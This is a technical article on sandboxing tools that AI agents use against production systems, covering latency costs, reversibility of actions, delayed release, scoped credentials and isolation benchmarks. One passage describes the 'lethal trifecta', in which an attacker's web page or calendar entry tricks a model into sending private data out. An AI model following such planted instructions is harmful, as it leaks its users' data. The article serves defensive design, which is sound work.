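# Sandboxing AI agent tools that act on production systems: latency costs and limits of feasibility

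## What a sandbox confines when an agent calls a tool

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out actions for it. The model itself only produces text. To read a file, restart a server or send a payment, it needs tools, which are programs that the surrounding software runs at the model's request. Many of these tools access production systems, which are the live systems that real users or a business depend on, as opposed to copies for development or testing.

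A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts the files, network, processes and resources available to the code inside it. The technique is decades older than language models, and web browsers and phone operating systems use it to run unvetted code. Engineers who apply it to agents meet the objections that a sandbox slows the agent down and that it cannot work when a tool's purpose is to change something outside the sandbox. Both objections depend on what happens between the model's request for an action and the resulting change.

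### The agent loop and the path of one call

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that turns a model into an agent in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program combines the user's instruction, a list of available tools and some facts about the machine into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

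Engineers call this cycle the agent loop, and the program that drives it the harness. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) defines the harness more broadly, as everything a multi-step agent needs between a person and the model's provider, including the rules on what may run without asking. A tool call is a structured request by the model, usually a tool's name and some arguments, that the harness carries out. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states in its guide *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own."

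Suppose a company tells an operations agent to free disk space on a live database server. The agent has four tools, which let it run a script (for instance, to add up file sizes from a listing), write a report file, query the database, and delete a storage volume, a virtual disk that the company rents from a cloud provider. After some queries, the model requests the deletion of a volume that appears to hold only old backups.

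The call begins as text containing the name of the deletion tool and the identifier of the volume. Nothing outside the conversation has changed yet, and the harness can still refuse the call. *From Translation to Superset* (2026), an account of a production coding agent, describes a typical sequence in which every call passes a policy check and then an approval check before the harness executes it in the sandbox.

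Next, some process has to run the tool's code. The harness may start one itself, as it does for a shell command, or it may pass the call to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common interface standard called the Model Context Protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that the harness sends the server the tool's name and arguments, and that the server returns content and, if something went wrong, an error. The server can be a process on the same machine or a remote service, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), and it may rely on a local database or another company's web service.

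The tool's code can delete the volume only by sending the cloud provider a request over the network, together with a credential, here an access key that identifies the company. The provider's service checks the key and, if the key permits it, deletes the volume. This is the first change to production. The tool process then passes the provider's confirmation to the harness, which adds it to the prompt. The confirmation only reports the deletion, so if the harness kills the tool process just after the request is sent, for example because of a timeout, the model receives an error even though the provider still deletes the volume.

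### Where the sandbox stands on that path

One common type of sandbox encloses individual commands. Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can both run each shell command under restrictions that the operating system enforces, and Anthropic notes that these restrictions also apply to any processes the command starts. A wider sandbox puts the whole agent, including its harness, inside a container or a virtual machine. According to Anthropic, this boundary also covers the agent's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that the harness triggers at set moments). A vendor can also keep the code off the user's machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a container for its chat product that runs on Anthropic's servers, lasts for one session and has no access to the user's files.

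The sandbox's file rules name the directories that code may read or write. Its network rules block all traffic or allow only certain destinations; the default mode in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* turns off network access for commands. Anthropic argues that an effective sandbox needs both restrictions, because code with unrestricted network access can send out any keys it can read, and code with unrestricted file access can escape the sandbox and regain network access. Process isolation gives the code its own view of what is running. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) cites Linux namespaces, which give a group of processes its own process numbers, network and file mounts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends limits on processor time, memory and elapsed time, so that a script stuck in a loop eventually ends.

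All of these rules concern operations such as opening a path or connecting to an address. Joshi writes that a sandbox profile matches "paths and operations, not file identity or intent". Joshi's catalogue draws mostly on one harness, the author's own, but this point follows from the form of the rules and should hold elsewhere. A rule can forbid connections to the cloud provider, but it can't tell from the address whether a request will delete an unused volume or the one with the customers' data on it.

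A sandbox may cover only some of the tools an agent calls. Bolin states that Codex's sandbox applies only to its shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails. Claude Code's command sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and the built-in file and web tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it. Anthropic first placed local MCP servers inside the virtual machine of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, but later moved them out, partly because some had to interact with local processes such as databases and so had to run on the host anyway.

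*Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of governance mechanisms at four large vendors, found that only OpenAI offered its own sandbox service for agents, while Anthropic, Google and Amazon Web Services left the implementation to the customer. This slightly understates what Anthropic offers, since it also runs a code-execution tool on its own servers, but it fits the tools that most agents use to act on a company's systems. A customer's sandbox cannot enclose a remote MCP server. OpenAI distinguishes MCP connections that start in the customer's environment, where the customer's network rules apply, from connections that start in OpenAI's service.

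### Where the code runs and where its effect lands

Even if the deletion tool ran in a strict virtual machine with an empty disk, it would still delete the volume in the cloud provider's data centre. This deletion is an outside effect, meaning a change or disclosure in a system beyond the sandbox. Restoring the sandbox from a snapshot, a saved copy of its files, would not bring the volume back.

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox protects them from theft but not from misuse. Anthropic keeps a Cowork user's credentials in the host's keychain, outside the virtual machine, so that code inside cannot steal them. But if a program outside the sandbox attaches the key to every request the tool sends, a mistaken deletion still goes through. A scoped credential limits the damage by permitting only named operations on named resources. For example, the key that OpenAI issues to the machine running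 an agent's tools can only connect that machine to the service.

Sorting tools by the place of their effect gives four classes.

| Class | Tool in the example | Where the effect lands | What a sandbox can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation only | Run a script on a file listing | In the returned result | Confine the code, barring flaws in the sandbox |
| Changes to a private workspace | Write a report file | In files inside the sandbox | Confine the change and, with a snapshot, undo it |
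| Reads from production | Query the database | In the agent's prompt, and as load on the database | Limit where the data can go next |
| Changes to production | Delete a storage volume | At the cloud provider | Limit which services the code can contact |

The case for sandboxing the private workspace is strong. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent design, credits the sandbox with making failures diagnosable and rollbacks feasible. This is right as long as everything that needs rolling back is inside the sandbox. Even reading from production carries risks. Anthropic warns that any set-up with outgoing network access can leak whatever data the agent can read. A heavy query can also slow a busy database for everyone else.

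A tool's class depends more on its connections than on its name. A shell tool belongs to the first class on an isolated machine and to the last on a machine that holds an administrator's key. The database tool can empty a table unless its credential limits it to reading. Anthropic observes that an agent with read-only database access can be deployed far more broadly than one that writes to production.

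A Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog post (2026) describes four hints that a server can attach to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with external entities. A tool without hints is treated as the worst case on all four. The hints do not distinguish a private workspace from production, and what counts as external depends on where the server runs. They also do not enforce anything, since a server can label a tool that deletes data as read-only. Codex requires approval for every MCP call to a tool labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only. This is a sensible way to handle contradictory labels, but it still relies on the server to apply the destructive label. The post recommends network controls and sandboxing where guarantees are needed.

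### The two objections

The objection about time concerns two delays. Start-up time, *s*, is the time needed to create a sandbox before its first command can run. Per-call overhead, *c*, is the time the sandbox adds to each tool call after that. For a task with *n* calls, sandboxing adds *s* + *nc* if the agent keeps one sandbox throughout, or *n*(*s* + *c*) if it creates a new one for every call.

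Joshi gives a per-call overhead of tens of milliseconds for a command sandbox on a desktop machine, plus about 14 milliseconds when the list of rules is long. If each call adds 40 milliseconds and starting a sandbox takes one second, a task with 200 calls takes nine seconds longer with one sandbox for the whole task, and almost three and a half minutes longer with a new sandbox for each call. These values are illustrative, but they show that sandboxing may be slow in one design and not in another that uses the same mechanism. Anthropic's three products also differ in how their sandboxes start: the chat product has to start a container, Cowork has to boot a full virtual machine, and Claude Code uses a low-latency sandbox native to the operating system.

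Whether the delay matters also depends on how long the task would take anyway and how much time the sandbox saves. The model may spend much of the task generating text. OpenAI says the sandbox lets Codex continue without stopping for confirmation while a task stays inside the boundary. If a person had to approve each command instead, each approval would usually take longer than 40 milliseconds.

The feasibility objection is a dilemma about tools meant to change a production system. A sandbox that blocks every route to the system makes such a tool useless, but one that leaves a route open allows everything the route permits, including the wrong change. Some definitions of sandboxing face this problem directly. *Beyond Training* applies the term to tools with side effects and defines it as an isolated environment where the tool can operate "without affecting the broader system". A tool that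 deletes cloud volumes could not work in such an environment. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* gives a more careful condition, that sandboxing is effective only if it mediates all relevant effects.

The first half of the dilemma is hard to dispute, but the second half is too strong if it means that a connected tool gains nothing from a sandbox. Even with the route to the cloud provider open, the sandbox keeps the tool's code away from the host's files and every other server. Access through that route can also be limited. For example, a credential that can delete only volumes marked as temporary leaves far less room for error than an administrator's key. In that case, though, the provider's credential check protects production, and the sandbox only ensures that the code has no other way in. The objection is strongest as the claim that a sandbox alone cannot distinguish the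 right change to production from the wrong one. That claim doesn't apply to computation or private workspaces, and it applies to production reads mainly because of the risk of disclosure. It is partly an empirical question whether other methods can make up for this limit, such as holding a change back, reversing it or rehearsing it on a copy.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show that an arrangement fails under any implementation, or which assumptions would make it work, but not how often those assumptions hold. Benchmarks of isolation mechanisms measure start-up time and per-call overhead under fixed conditions. Measuring how much of an agent's working time these delays take up requires timing traces of agents at work, which describe only the agents and tasks recorded.

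Controlled experiments with agents can repeat one situation many times and record what the agent does. In *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, the harness runs on the host while the tool calls run in a container without network access, and the software records every change to the files. One task, similar to the disk-space example, includes a relocation tool that moves files within a limited scope and a "reclaim" tool that deletes a whole shared cache. *HarnessRisk* (2026) replaces email, payment and deployment services with local imitations and starts each run in a fresh environment with synthetic credentials. Such experiments provide good evidence about which actions an agent chooses but weak evidence about what a live service would do next, since none is involved.

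Engineering reports from companies describe sandboxes under real use, including failures that no laboratory had tested for, but the companies choose what to publish. A survey of practitioners includes people who publish nothing, but it records only what they say they do. Incident reports can prove that a kind of failure is possible outside the laboratory, but they can't give a failure rate because nobody counts the deletions and other actions that went as intended.

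## Theory: how far isolation can contain a change to an outside system

A sandbox can restore only the state it stores. Let *S* be the files and memory inside the sandbox, and let *W* be the state of every system outside it. A tool call turns (*S*, *W*) into (*S′*, *W′*). Restoring a snapshot taken before the call gives (*S*, *W′*). If the call only ran a script that added up file sizes, *W′* equals *W*, so the restore undoes every change. If the call deleted a cloud storage volume, getting it back takes another request to the provider, which works only if the provider offers an operation that recreates the volume and accepts the agent's key for that operation.

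This holds for every sandbox, however it enforces its rules, but it depends on where the sandbox's boundary is. A sandbox that also contained the storage service could restore the volume, but that service would be a copy, so nothing the agent did would change production. When the real production system is outside the boundary, the sandbox can only block a request before it reaches that system.

Restoring the sandbox can even make things worse if the harness also resets the conversation, because the agent loses its record of the deletion while the volume is still gone.

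### Output commit and sagas

Engineers met this problem long before language models, in programs that run on several machines and have to survive crashes. Such a program regularly saves snapshots of its processes, called checkpoints, and restarts from one after a failure. *A survey of rollback-recovery protocols in message-passing systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) explains that if a process returns to a point before it sent a message, the receiver has to return to a point before the message arrived. Otherwise the receiver holds a message that the sender, in its restored state, has no record of sending. The outside world can't be rolled back this way. A printer can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine can't recover the money it has paid out.

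Before the program sends anything outside, it must therefore make sure that it can recover the state it sent from, whatever fails later. This is called the output commit problem. One solution is to write the necessary records to safe storage before releasing the output, which adds a short delay. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes agent snapshots' inability to undo outside effects as an instance of the same problem.

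The problem is harder for agents, partly because log-based recovery relies on a restarted process reaching the same state when it receives the same events in the same order. A language model usually samples its output at random, so it can make a different decision from the same checkpoint, as *Safe to Resume?* (2026) notes. The harness could record the model's outputs and replay them, but an operator who rolls an agent back after a mistake wants it to do something different. Crash recovery also doesn't protect against mistakes, because it can restore a request that named the wrong volume. Discovering that error can take far longer than writing a log.

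The harness also can't keep its records accurate just by changing when it writes them. If it deletes the volume before recording the deletion, a crash in between leaves a deletion without a record. If it writes the record first, a crash can leave a record of a deletion that never happened. *Safe to Resume?* concludes that consistency needs additional mechanisms, such as transactions or a guarantee that repeating a request has no further effect.

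Database researchers had a related problem with transactions, groups of operations that take effect together or not at all. A long-running transaction holds database resources and delays shorter transactions. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed writing such a job as a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, with other users' transactions free to run in between. The database system guarantees that either all the steps succeed or compensating transactions run "to amend a partial execution".

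Compensating for a completed step can leave some of its effects in place. Other transactions can run between the steps, so another program may already have used a step's result by the time the compensation runs. The same limit applies to an agent's compensating action, a second action meant to reverse the consequences of an earlier one. For example, a refund after a mistaken charge returns the money, but the customer may have overdrawn the account in the meantime.

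### Which actions an agent can undo

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies these ideas to agents. It divides an agent's state into epistemic state (the conversation and the information the agent has gathered) and world state (what its actions have changed in the environment). The harness can always roll back epistemic state by truncating the conversation to an earlier point, but whether it can roll back world state depends on the actions that produced it.

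In this scheme, the files in a sandbox count as world state, but a snapshot makes them as easy to restore as the conversation. For sandboxing, it is more useful to distinguish between what the snapshot covers and what it doesn't. *Cordon* (2026), a design that treats an agent's task as a transaction, makes this distinction and guarantees full rollback only for recoverable local state.

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes, shown here with storage volumes as examples.

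| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Leaves world state unchanged | List the volumes |
| Reversible | Has an exact inverse | Detach an unused volume, which the agent can reattach |
| Compensable | Has no exact inverse, but a second action can lead to an acceptable state | Delete a volume of which last night's copy exists |
| Irreversible | Has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost | Delete a volume with the only copy of its data |

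They call the read-only class "idempotent", which is misleading. An action is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further, and that is also true of deleting a volume.

The last two rows contain the same call to the same tool, so an action's class depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. This matters for the main result of Zhai and colleagues, who prove that if a user's wishes change and a compensable action no longer fits them, some cost is unavoidable. If an irreversible action no longer fits, no planner can fully satisfy the user. The proof works through the definitions case by case and is sound, but its usefulness depends on how well actions are classified.

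Zhai and colleagues' corollary about frequency is less convincing. They define the reversibility ratio *ρ* as the share of a task's available tools that are read-only or reversible, and infer that a run of *n* steps contains, on average, at least (1 − *ρ*)*n* actions with an unavoidable cost. The operations agent has four tools, and only the deletion tool is neither read-only nor reversible, so *ρ* is 3/4. A run of 200 calls should then contain at least 50 deletions on average, which is implausible for an agent that mostly sends queries. The inference depends on the agent calling all its tools equally often.

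*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives a stricter test for exact restoration, with three requirements. First, someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, so last night's copy is not enough if the volume has changed since. Second, the agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have the authority to write that state back, which rules out a key that can delete volumes but not create them. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log of the deletion may help with the first requirement but not the other two.

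Their scale runs from R0, for reads, to R4, which covers disclosures and any call the classifier doesn't recognise. R1 requires exact restoration, while R2 allows a limited difference that the user accepts. In one of their tests, removing a newly created table from an SQLite database left an empty internal table behind, so the database wasn't exactly restored, though most users wouldn't care. Exact restoration can be a mistake, because putting back an old version of a file erases anything a colleague has added since.

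### Why MCP hints do not settle the class

The hints that a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server attaches to its tools don't correspond to these classes. The protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. Sending an email is additive because it creates a message and removes nothing, so a server can truthfully label an email tool as non-destructive even though nobody can take the message back. A tool that deletes files may count as destructive even if the storage service can restore them all.

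A label on a single tool, such as the read-only hint, can't show what happens to data after the tool reads it or how the tools in a session combine. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a tool that searches emails, whose risk depends on the other tools in the session. It cites what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. With all three, an attacker who controls one web page or calendar entry can trick the model into reading private data and sending it out.

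The hint that a call is safe to repeat applies only to calls with the same arguments. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may write a slightly different request after a restore, and the server then treats it as new.

Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints for 481 tools with their own register of classes. They converted the hints to the R0–R4 scale by a fixed rule and got a different class for 118 tools, higher in 85 cases and lower in 33. The rule can't produce R2, because no hint concerns compensation. The 118 differences shouldn't all be counted as faulty hints, because the register is a draft that its makers prepared with AI assistance. When one of them rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's proposals, only 75 ratings matched the register. The comparison is better evidence that the hints leave out compensation than that they are inaccurate.

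### Five ways to handle the deletion

Suppose the company has used up its storage quota with the cloud provider. The agent plans to delete the old volume and use the freed quota to enlarge the database server's disk. The harness can refuse the deletion request, redirect it to a copy, delay it, carry it out and compensate later if necessary, or carry it out under a scoped credential.

Refusing the call keeps the volume but leaves the disk full until a person deals with it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that refuses only some calls. For every tool that changes something, a human expert first records which other tool reverses it and how completely. Before a call runs, the filter looks for a sequence of calls that would undo it and scores each step between 0 and 1. The sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and the filter refuses the call if no complete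 sequence exists or the score is below 0.80. It therefore refuses irreversible actions, which score 0, and calls whose only compensation loses a quarter of the value, which score at most 0.75.

Kang and colleagues tested the filter with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The average reward for completing tasks rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Qwen3.5-27B, which had the best airline score without the filter, did worse with it for all three companies, and its retail score fell from 0.383 to 0.173. A plausible reason is that customers often ask for things that are hard to reverse, such as changing an order. The reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so these results show only how refusal affects task completion.

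If the harness redirects the call to a copy of the storage system, the agent can carry on. The copy confirms the deletion, the agent enlarges the copied disk, and a reviewer can inspect the outcome. Many companies already keep such a copy, called a staging environment, to try out changes. But the production disk is still full, and somebody has to decide whether to repeat the deletion there. The copy may also lack something that depends on the old volume, such as an accounting program that reads it once a month. The test would then succeed even though the real deletion would break the accounts.

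With delayed release, the harness holds outside effects in a queue until it has checked the whole task. *Cordon* states the condition for releasing them formally. In slightly simplified notation, it is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*L*).

The harness may make the task *T* final only if *T* is valid under the constraints *C* (the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy), the outside effects *E* are still in the queue, and the harness can still restore the local state *L*. If the check fails, the harness empties the queue and the effects never reach an outside system.

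In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) delay tool calls only where they consider it necessary. Their software sits between the agent and its tools. It carries out reversible calls at once and returns the provider's real confirmation, but holds irreversible calls, such as emails and money transfers, and returns only a notice that they are queued. In their main example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. The email can be delayed because no later step depends on it.

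The deletion is different because the agent can't enlarge the database disk until the provider frees the quota. If the agent receives only a "queued" message, its next request either fails or is queued too, and the agent can't verify that the database has enough space. The harness releases the deletion only after checking the finished task, but the agent can't finish the task without the deletion. The same deadlock occurs whenever a later call needs something that only the real service can supply, such as the network address of a new server.

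The harness could release the deletion early, as a small transaction of its own. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend transactions of roughly this size, each covering one phase of the agent's work. The whole task then becomes a saga, and if the enlargement fails, the volume will already have been deleted. The harness could instead give the agent a predicted result and let it continue, but if the provider later rejects the deletion, every step that relied on the prediction is worthless.

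Delay also helps only if the final check can detect a mistake. Mohammadi and colleagues let users attach such a check but leave them to decide what it tests. A check that can't tell customer data from old backups will still release the wrong deletion, only later. Someone else may also start using the volume while the request waits. Mohammadi and colleagues' software cancels a waiting task if another task has changed something it read, but it detects only changes made through the software itself.

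If a queue holds two irreversible actions, the second may fail after the first has gone out. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, no layer above the services can rule this out. The services would have to support a joint commit protocol, which web interfaces and mail servers generally do not.

Carrying out the deletion at once and compensating later avoids the stall. The agent gets a real confirmation, enlarges the disk and finishes. If someone later needs the volume, the harness creates a new one from the latest copy. Anything written after that copy is lost, and programs that looked for the volume in the meantime will have failed. The new volume may also have a different identifier from the one in those programs' settings. Without a copy, the harness can't restore the volume. It could make a copy before every deletion, but that takes storage, which the account has run out of. Compensation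 can also fail, and Mohammadi and colleagues report such cases to the operator as unresolved.

A scoped credential limits which deletions are possible. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) bases this limit on attenuation, the principle that anyone who delegates a task passes on only part of their own authority. If *C*₁ to *Cₖ* are the sets of actions permitted to each member of a delegation chain, the last agent may perform only the actions in *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *Cₖ*. Suppose an engineer may delete any volume, a planning agent only volumes in the database team's account, and the operations agent only volumes marked as temporary. The operations agent can then delete only temporary volumes in that account.

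This prevents many wrong deletions without delaying the right ones. But if the old volume lacks the mark, the credential blocks its deletion, and if someone has mistakenly marked the customers' volume as temporary, the provider deletes it. Limits on single calls also miss dangerous sequences. Tallam warns of individually permitted actions that together change a business process in a way nobody authorised. For example, an agent with permission to delete either of two backups could delete both, leaving no backup.

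### Services that can reverse their own changes

The argument so far applies to outside services that keep nothing of their earlier state after carrying out a request. Many services can preserve that state, which considerably weakens the claim that sandboxing is infeasible for tools that change production systems.

A database with transactions lets an agent delete rows, query the result and then cancel everything. The agent sees the real outcome before it becomes final, so it does not stall as it would with delayed release. But an agent that waits for a language model between calls may keep a transaction open for minutes, and other users may have to wait for the resources it holds, which is the problem Garcia-Molina and Salem wanted to avoid.

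A storage service that keeps old versions makes overwriting a file reversible. A preview reports what a request would change without changing it, so the harness can check which volumes a deletion would affect before releasing it, although that information may be out of date by then. With recoverable deletion, the provider hides the volume and destroys it only after a set period, such as seven days. Until then the deletion can be undone, even if the company has changed nothing about its sandbox.

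Recoverable deletion works only if somebody notices the mistake within the seven days and the agent's key does not also permit immediate destruction. If the hidden volume still counts towards the quota, the deletion frees no space until it becomes final, so the agent is stuck again.

Zhai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their theory, arguing that a better planner or model cannot lower the cost of undoing an action. Only changes to the tools can, they argue, such as adding compensating operations or arranging the work so that irreversible steps come late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reviews several agent recovery systems from 2026 and finds that all still depend on how the provider handles effects that have already gone out. There is also little research on the agent's side. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, Ding, Nannapaneni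 and colleagues (2026) call rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of that state.

Feasibility therefore depends on both the sandbox and the service. The same sandbox may be adequate for an agent that edits a database with transactions but not for one that transfers money. In both cases, the sandbox still has to block every route to the service that bypasses the controlled calls. For example, the software of Mohammadi and colleagues controls only the calls that pass through it, so a network rule has to stop shell commands from contacting the provider directly.

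### Effects that no service can reverse

Even a cooperative service cannot undo a disclosure. If an agent sends a customer list to the wrong address, the mail service may be able to delete the stored message, but it cannot remove a copy the recipient has downloaded or what the recipient remembers. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in class R4, even if the sender can delete the message. Under their scheme, a company with a good backup may lower the class of other actions, but never that of a disclosure.

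Zhai and colleagues class ordinary email as compensable because the sender can follow up with a correction, while Mohammadi and colleagues class it as irreversible because nobody can unsend it. Each view fits some emails. A correction fixes a wrong meeting time but not a leaked password. The company can still change the password, but it has no similar remedy for a leaked medical record.

A disclosure can also happen in a call that looks like a read. Zhai and colleagues class fetching a web page as an action that leaves the world unchanged, but the requested address can carry data to whoever runs the server. Waghmare and Sufi address this by tracking the whole session. Once the agent has read any data, their guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list. A sandbox is particularly useful here because its network rules act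 before the data leave, but those rules can't stop an approved destination, such as the company's own mail service, from passing the data on.

Physical actions, payments the recipient won't return and the destruction of the only copy of some data are also final. Some consequences remain even when the service fully reverses the change. If the provider restores the volume after an hour, the company still doesn't get back the orders it missed while the database was down.

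## Benchmarks of isolation: start-up time, system calls and file access

The start-up time *s* and the per-call overhead *c* depend on how a sandbox separates code from the rest of the machine. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls files, memory and network connections. Programs send it requests, such as to open a file or send data, through system calls, and a single tool call can involve thousands of them. Sandboxes differ mainly in what handles these system calls and in how much has to be set up before the first one.

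Many of the benchmarks come from serverless computing, where a cloud company runs a customer's function on request and may have to create a new sandbox for it. An agent that keeps one sandbox for a whole task waits for it to start only once.

### Restrictions on an ordinary process

The lightest sandbox is an ordinary process with fewer rights. On Linux, seccomp filters system calls by type, Landlock limits the files and network ports a process may use, and bubblewrap, a small launcher, combines namespaces with a seccomp filter. macOS has a comparable mechanism, Seatbelt. The kernel checks most such rules during system calls the program would make anyway, so most of the delay comes from setting the rules up.

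In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) measured the overhead of their own sandbox, which combines Landlock and seccomp. On a six-core AMD workstation with 8 GB of memory, a command that only prints text took about 6 milliseconds, 5 more than without the sandbox. Redis, an in-memory database, handled 75,200 write requests per second inside the sandbox and 75,500 outside, a difference within measurement noise. In a Docker container, Redis reached about 76% of its unsandboxed speed.

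Some rules need information that the kernel's static checks don't use. If a policy names particular hosts, the kernel passes each message to a supervisor process, which checks the destination and sends the message itself. With this policy, the round trip for a small message between two sandboxed programs rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. Docker took 19 microseconds because the kernel handled its traffic directly. Whether the sandbox is faster or slower than Docker therefore depends on the rules it enforces.

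The sandboxed process still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let the process escape. Wang and Zheng do not try to stop attacks that exploit such flaws, and they recommend using a small virtual machine when hostile customers share a computer.

### Containers and user-space kernels

A container combines namespaces, limits on memory and processor time, and an image, which is a file system that holds the program and its libraries. Its programs also call the host's kernel directly, so they compute at nearly normal speed. The start-up delay comes from preparing the image and the namespaces.

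*A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (van Rijn and Rellermeyer, 2021) reports an independent benchmark at TU Delft that started each platform 300 times on a server with two AMD EPYC processors and 256 GB of memory. A Docker container took about 100 milliseconds from creation to exit. Docker's background service added about 250 milliseconds, so the 100-millisecond figure presumably applies to containers started without it. Wang and Zheng's comparison implies about 260 milliseconds. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) gives 381 milliseconds for Docker and 740 milliseconds more for the virtual machines of Edera, the authors' employer.

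All containers on a machine share one kernel, so, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out, a kernel bug that affects one container affects all of them. Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel. Its two main parts are the Sentry, a kernel that runs as an ordinary program and answers the container's system calls, and the Gofer, a separate process that gives the container access to files. When a program opens a file on the host, the Sentry intercepts the call and sends a request to the Gofer, which opens the file and passes it back.

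Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured each part of this route in *The True Cost of Containing*, using a server with two eight-core Intel processors and 128 GB of memory. They built three versions of a simple system call that gets the time. The call took 0.29 microseconds in an ordinary container. In the faster of gVisor's two modes, the version that the Sentry handled alone took 0.63 microseconds, the one that required a call to the host took about 6, and the one that needed the Gofer took 45.5. Opening and closing a file on the host took 518 microseconds with gVisor, compared with 2.4 in an ordinary container. A one-gigabyte download with gVisor ran at about a third of normal speed, but a one-megabyte download was about as fast as usual.

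Start-up times differed much less. Creating and removing a container took 1.12 seconds with gVisor and 1.01 seconds without it. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer measured a start-up time of about 190 milliseconds for gVisor, roughly 90 milliseconds more than for Docker.

Later figures are harder to compare. *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant* (gVisor, 2021) reports that intercepting a system call takes about 800 nanoseconds, while a normal call takes about 70. gVisor (2023) still attributes significant overhead to the Gofer and explains that the design was meant for remote file systems, although the files are usually on the same machine. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, reports a 20–40% overhead for sequential file reads. This doesn't show that opening files has become fast, since a sequential read opens a file once and then moves a lot of data.

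Researchers also disagree about how much the extra kernel protects the host. Young and colleagues count 211 types of system call that the Sentry offers to programs, but only 55 that it makes to the host. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer found that gVisor and Kata, a container system based on virtual machines, made more system calls to the host than ordinary containers did, and concluded that any security advantage must come from several layers of defence. Both findings can be true, because a few types of call can run a large part of the kernel's code.

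### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own kernel on virtual hardware. *Aquifer* (2026) explains why creating one takes longer than starting a process. The host has to allocate new kernel objects, virtual processors, network and disk devices and a memory layout for each machine, because machines can't share them, and then the guest's kernel has to boot.

Amazon's Firecracker shortens start-up time by offering only a few virtual devices. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports a boot time of 125 milliseconds. The test ran on an Amazon server with 48 processor cores and 384 GB of memory, using a stripped-down kernel and no network. A network device added about 20 milliseconds, and the standard Ubuntu kernel added 900.

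Their timer stopped when the guest's first process started. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer, who consider this unfair to other systems, measured about 350 milliseconds from creation to exit. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) found 700 to 1,300 milliseconds when a production framework started the machine, partly because the framework also attached a disk with the function's image. Kata, which boots a virtual machine and then sets up a container inside it, took about 600 milliseconds in the Delft benchmark.

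The guest's operating system accounts for much of this time. Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues (2025), in *WebAssembly and Unikernels*, ran Firecracker with a unikernel, a program compiled together with only the operating-system parts it needs. On an eight-core AMD machine with 16 GB of memory, this setup started in 94.1 milliseconds on average, or 30.1 if the network and other components were already set up. *Nanvix* (2026) presents a new operating system for serverless functions and reports start-up times two orders of magnitude shorter than for systems that boot Linux, with about a tenth of the memory use. These are its developers' own results.

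Once a virtual machine is running, the processor executes its instructions directly. Firecracker added about 3 MB of memory per machine to what the guest was assigned, compared with about 131 MB for QEMU, a general-purpose alternative. Firecracker handled disk requests one at a time, so Agache and colleagues measured only about 13,000 small random reads per second on a disk capable of 340,000. Network throughput was about 15 gigabits per second, compared with 44 on the host. They expected to improve both, so these disk and network figures are mainly of historical interest.

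Amazon also keeps some machines running in reserve, which uses memory but spares users the boot time as long as demand stays within the reserve. The average number it needs is the rate of new requests multiplied by the time to create a machine. At eight requests per second and a creation time of 125 milliseconds, that is one machine. If creation took 1.3 seconds, Amazon would need about ten, which would use more memory.

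### WebAssembly

WebAssembly isolates code at the level of the programming language. A compiler turns the program into a portable instruction format, and a runtime translates that into machine code. The program has its own block of memory and can access files or the network only through functions the runtime provides. It needs no kernel of its own, so a small program can start very quickly.

Fiasco and colleagues tested Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, under software they had written. A function that returned its input started in 5.6 milliseconds on average. One that drew a mathematical figure took 16.9 milliseconds, and one that edited images took 188 because the runtime first had to compile a large image library. Firecracker started each function in 94 to 96 milliseconds. It also ran the image function faster, in 101 milliseconds compared with Wasmtime's 149.

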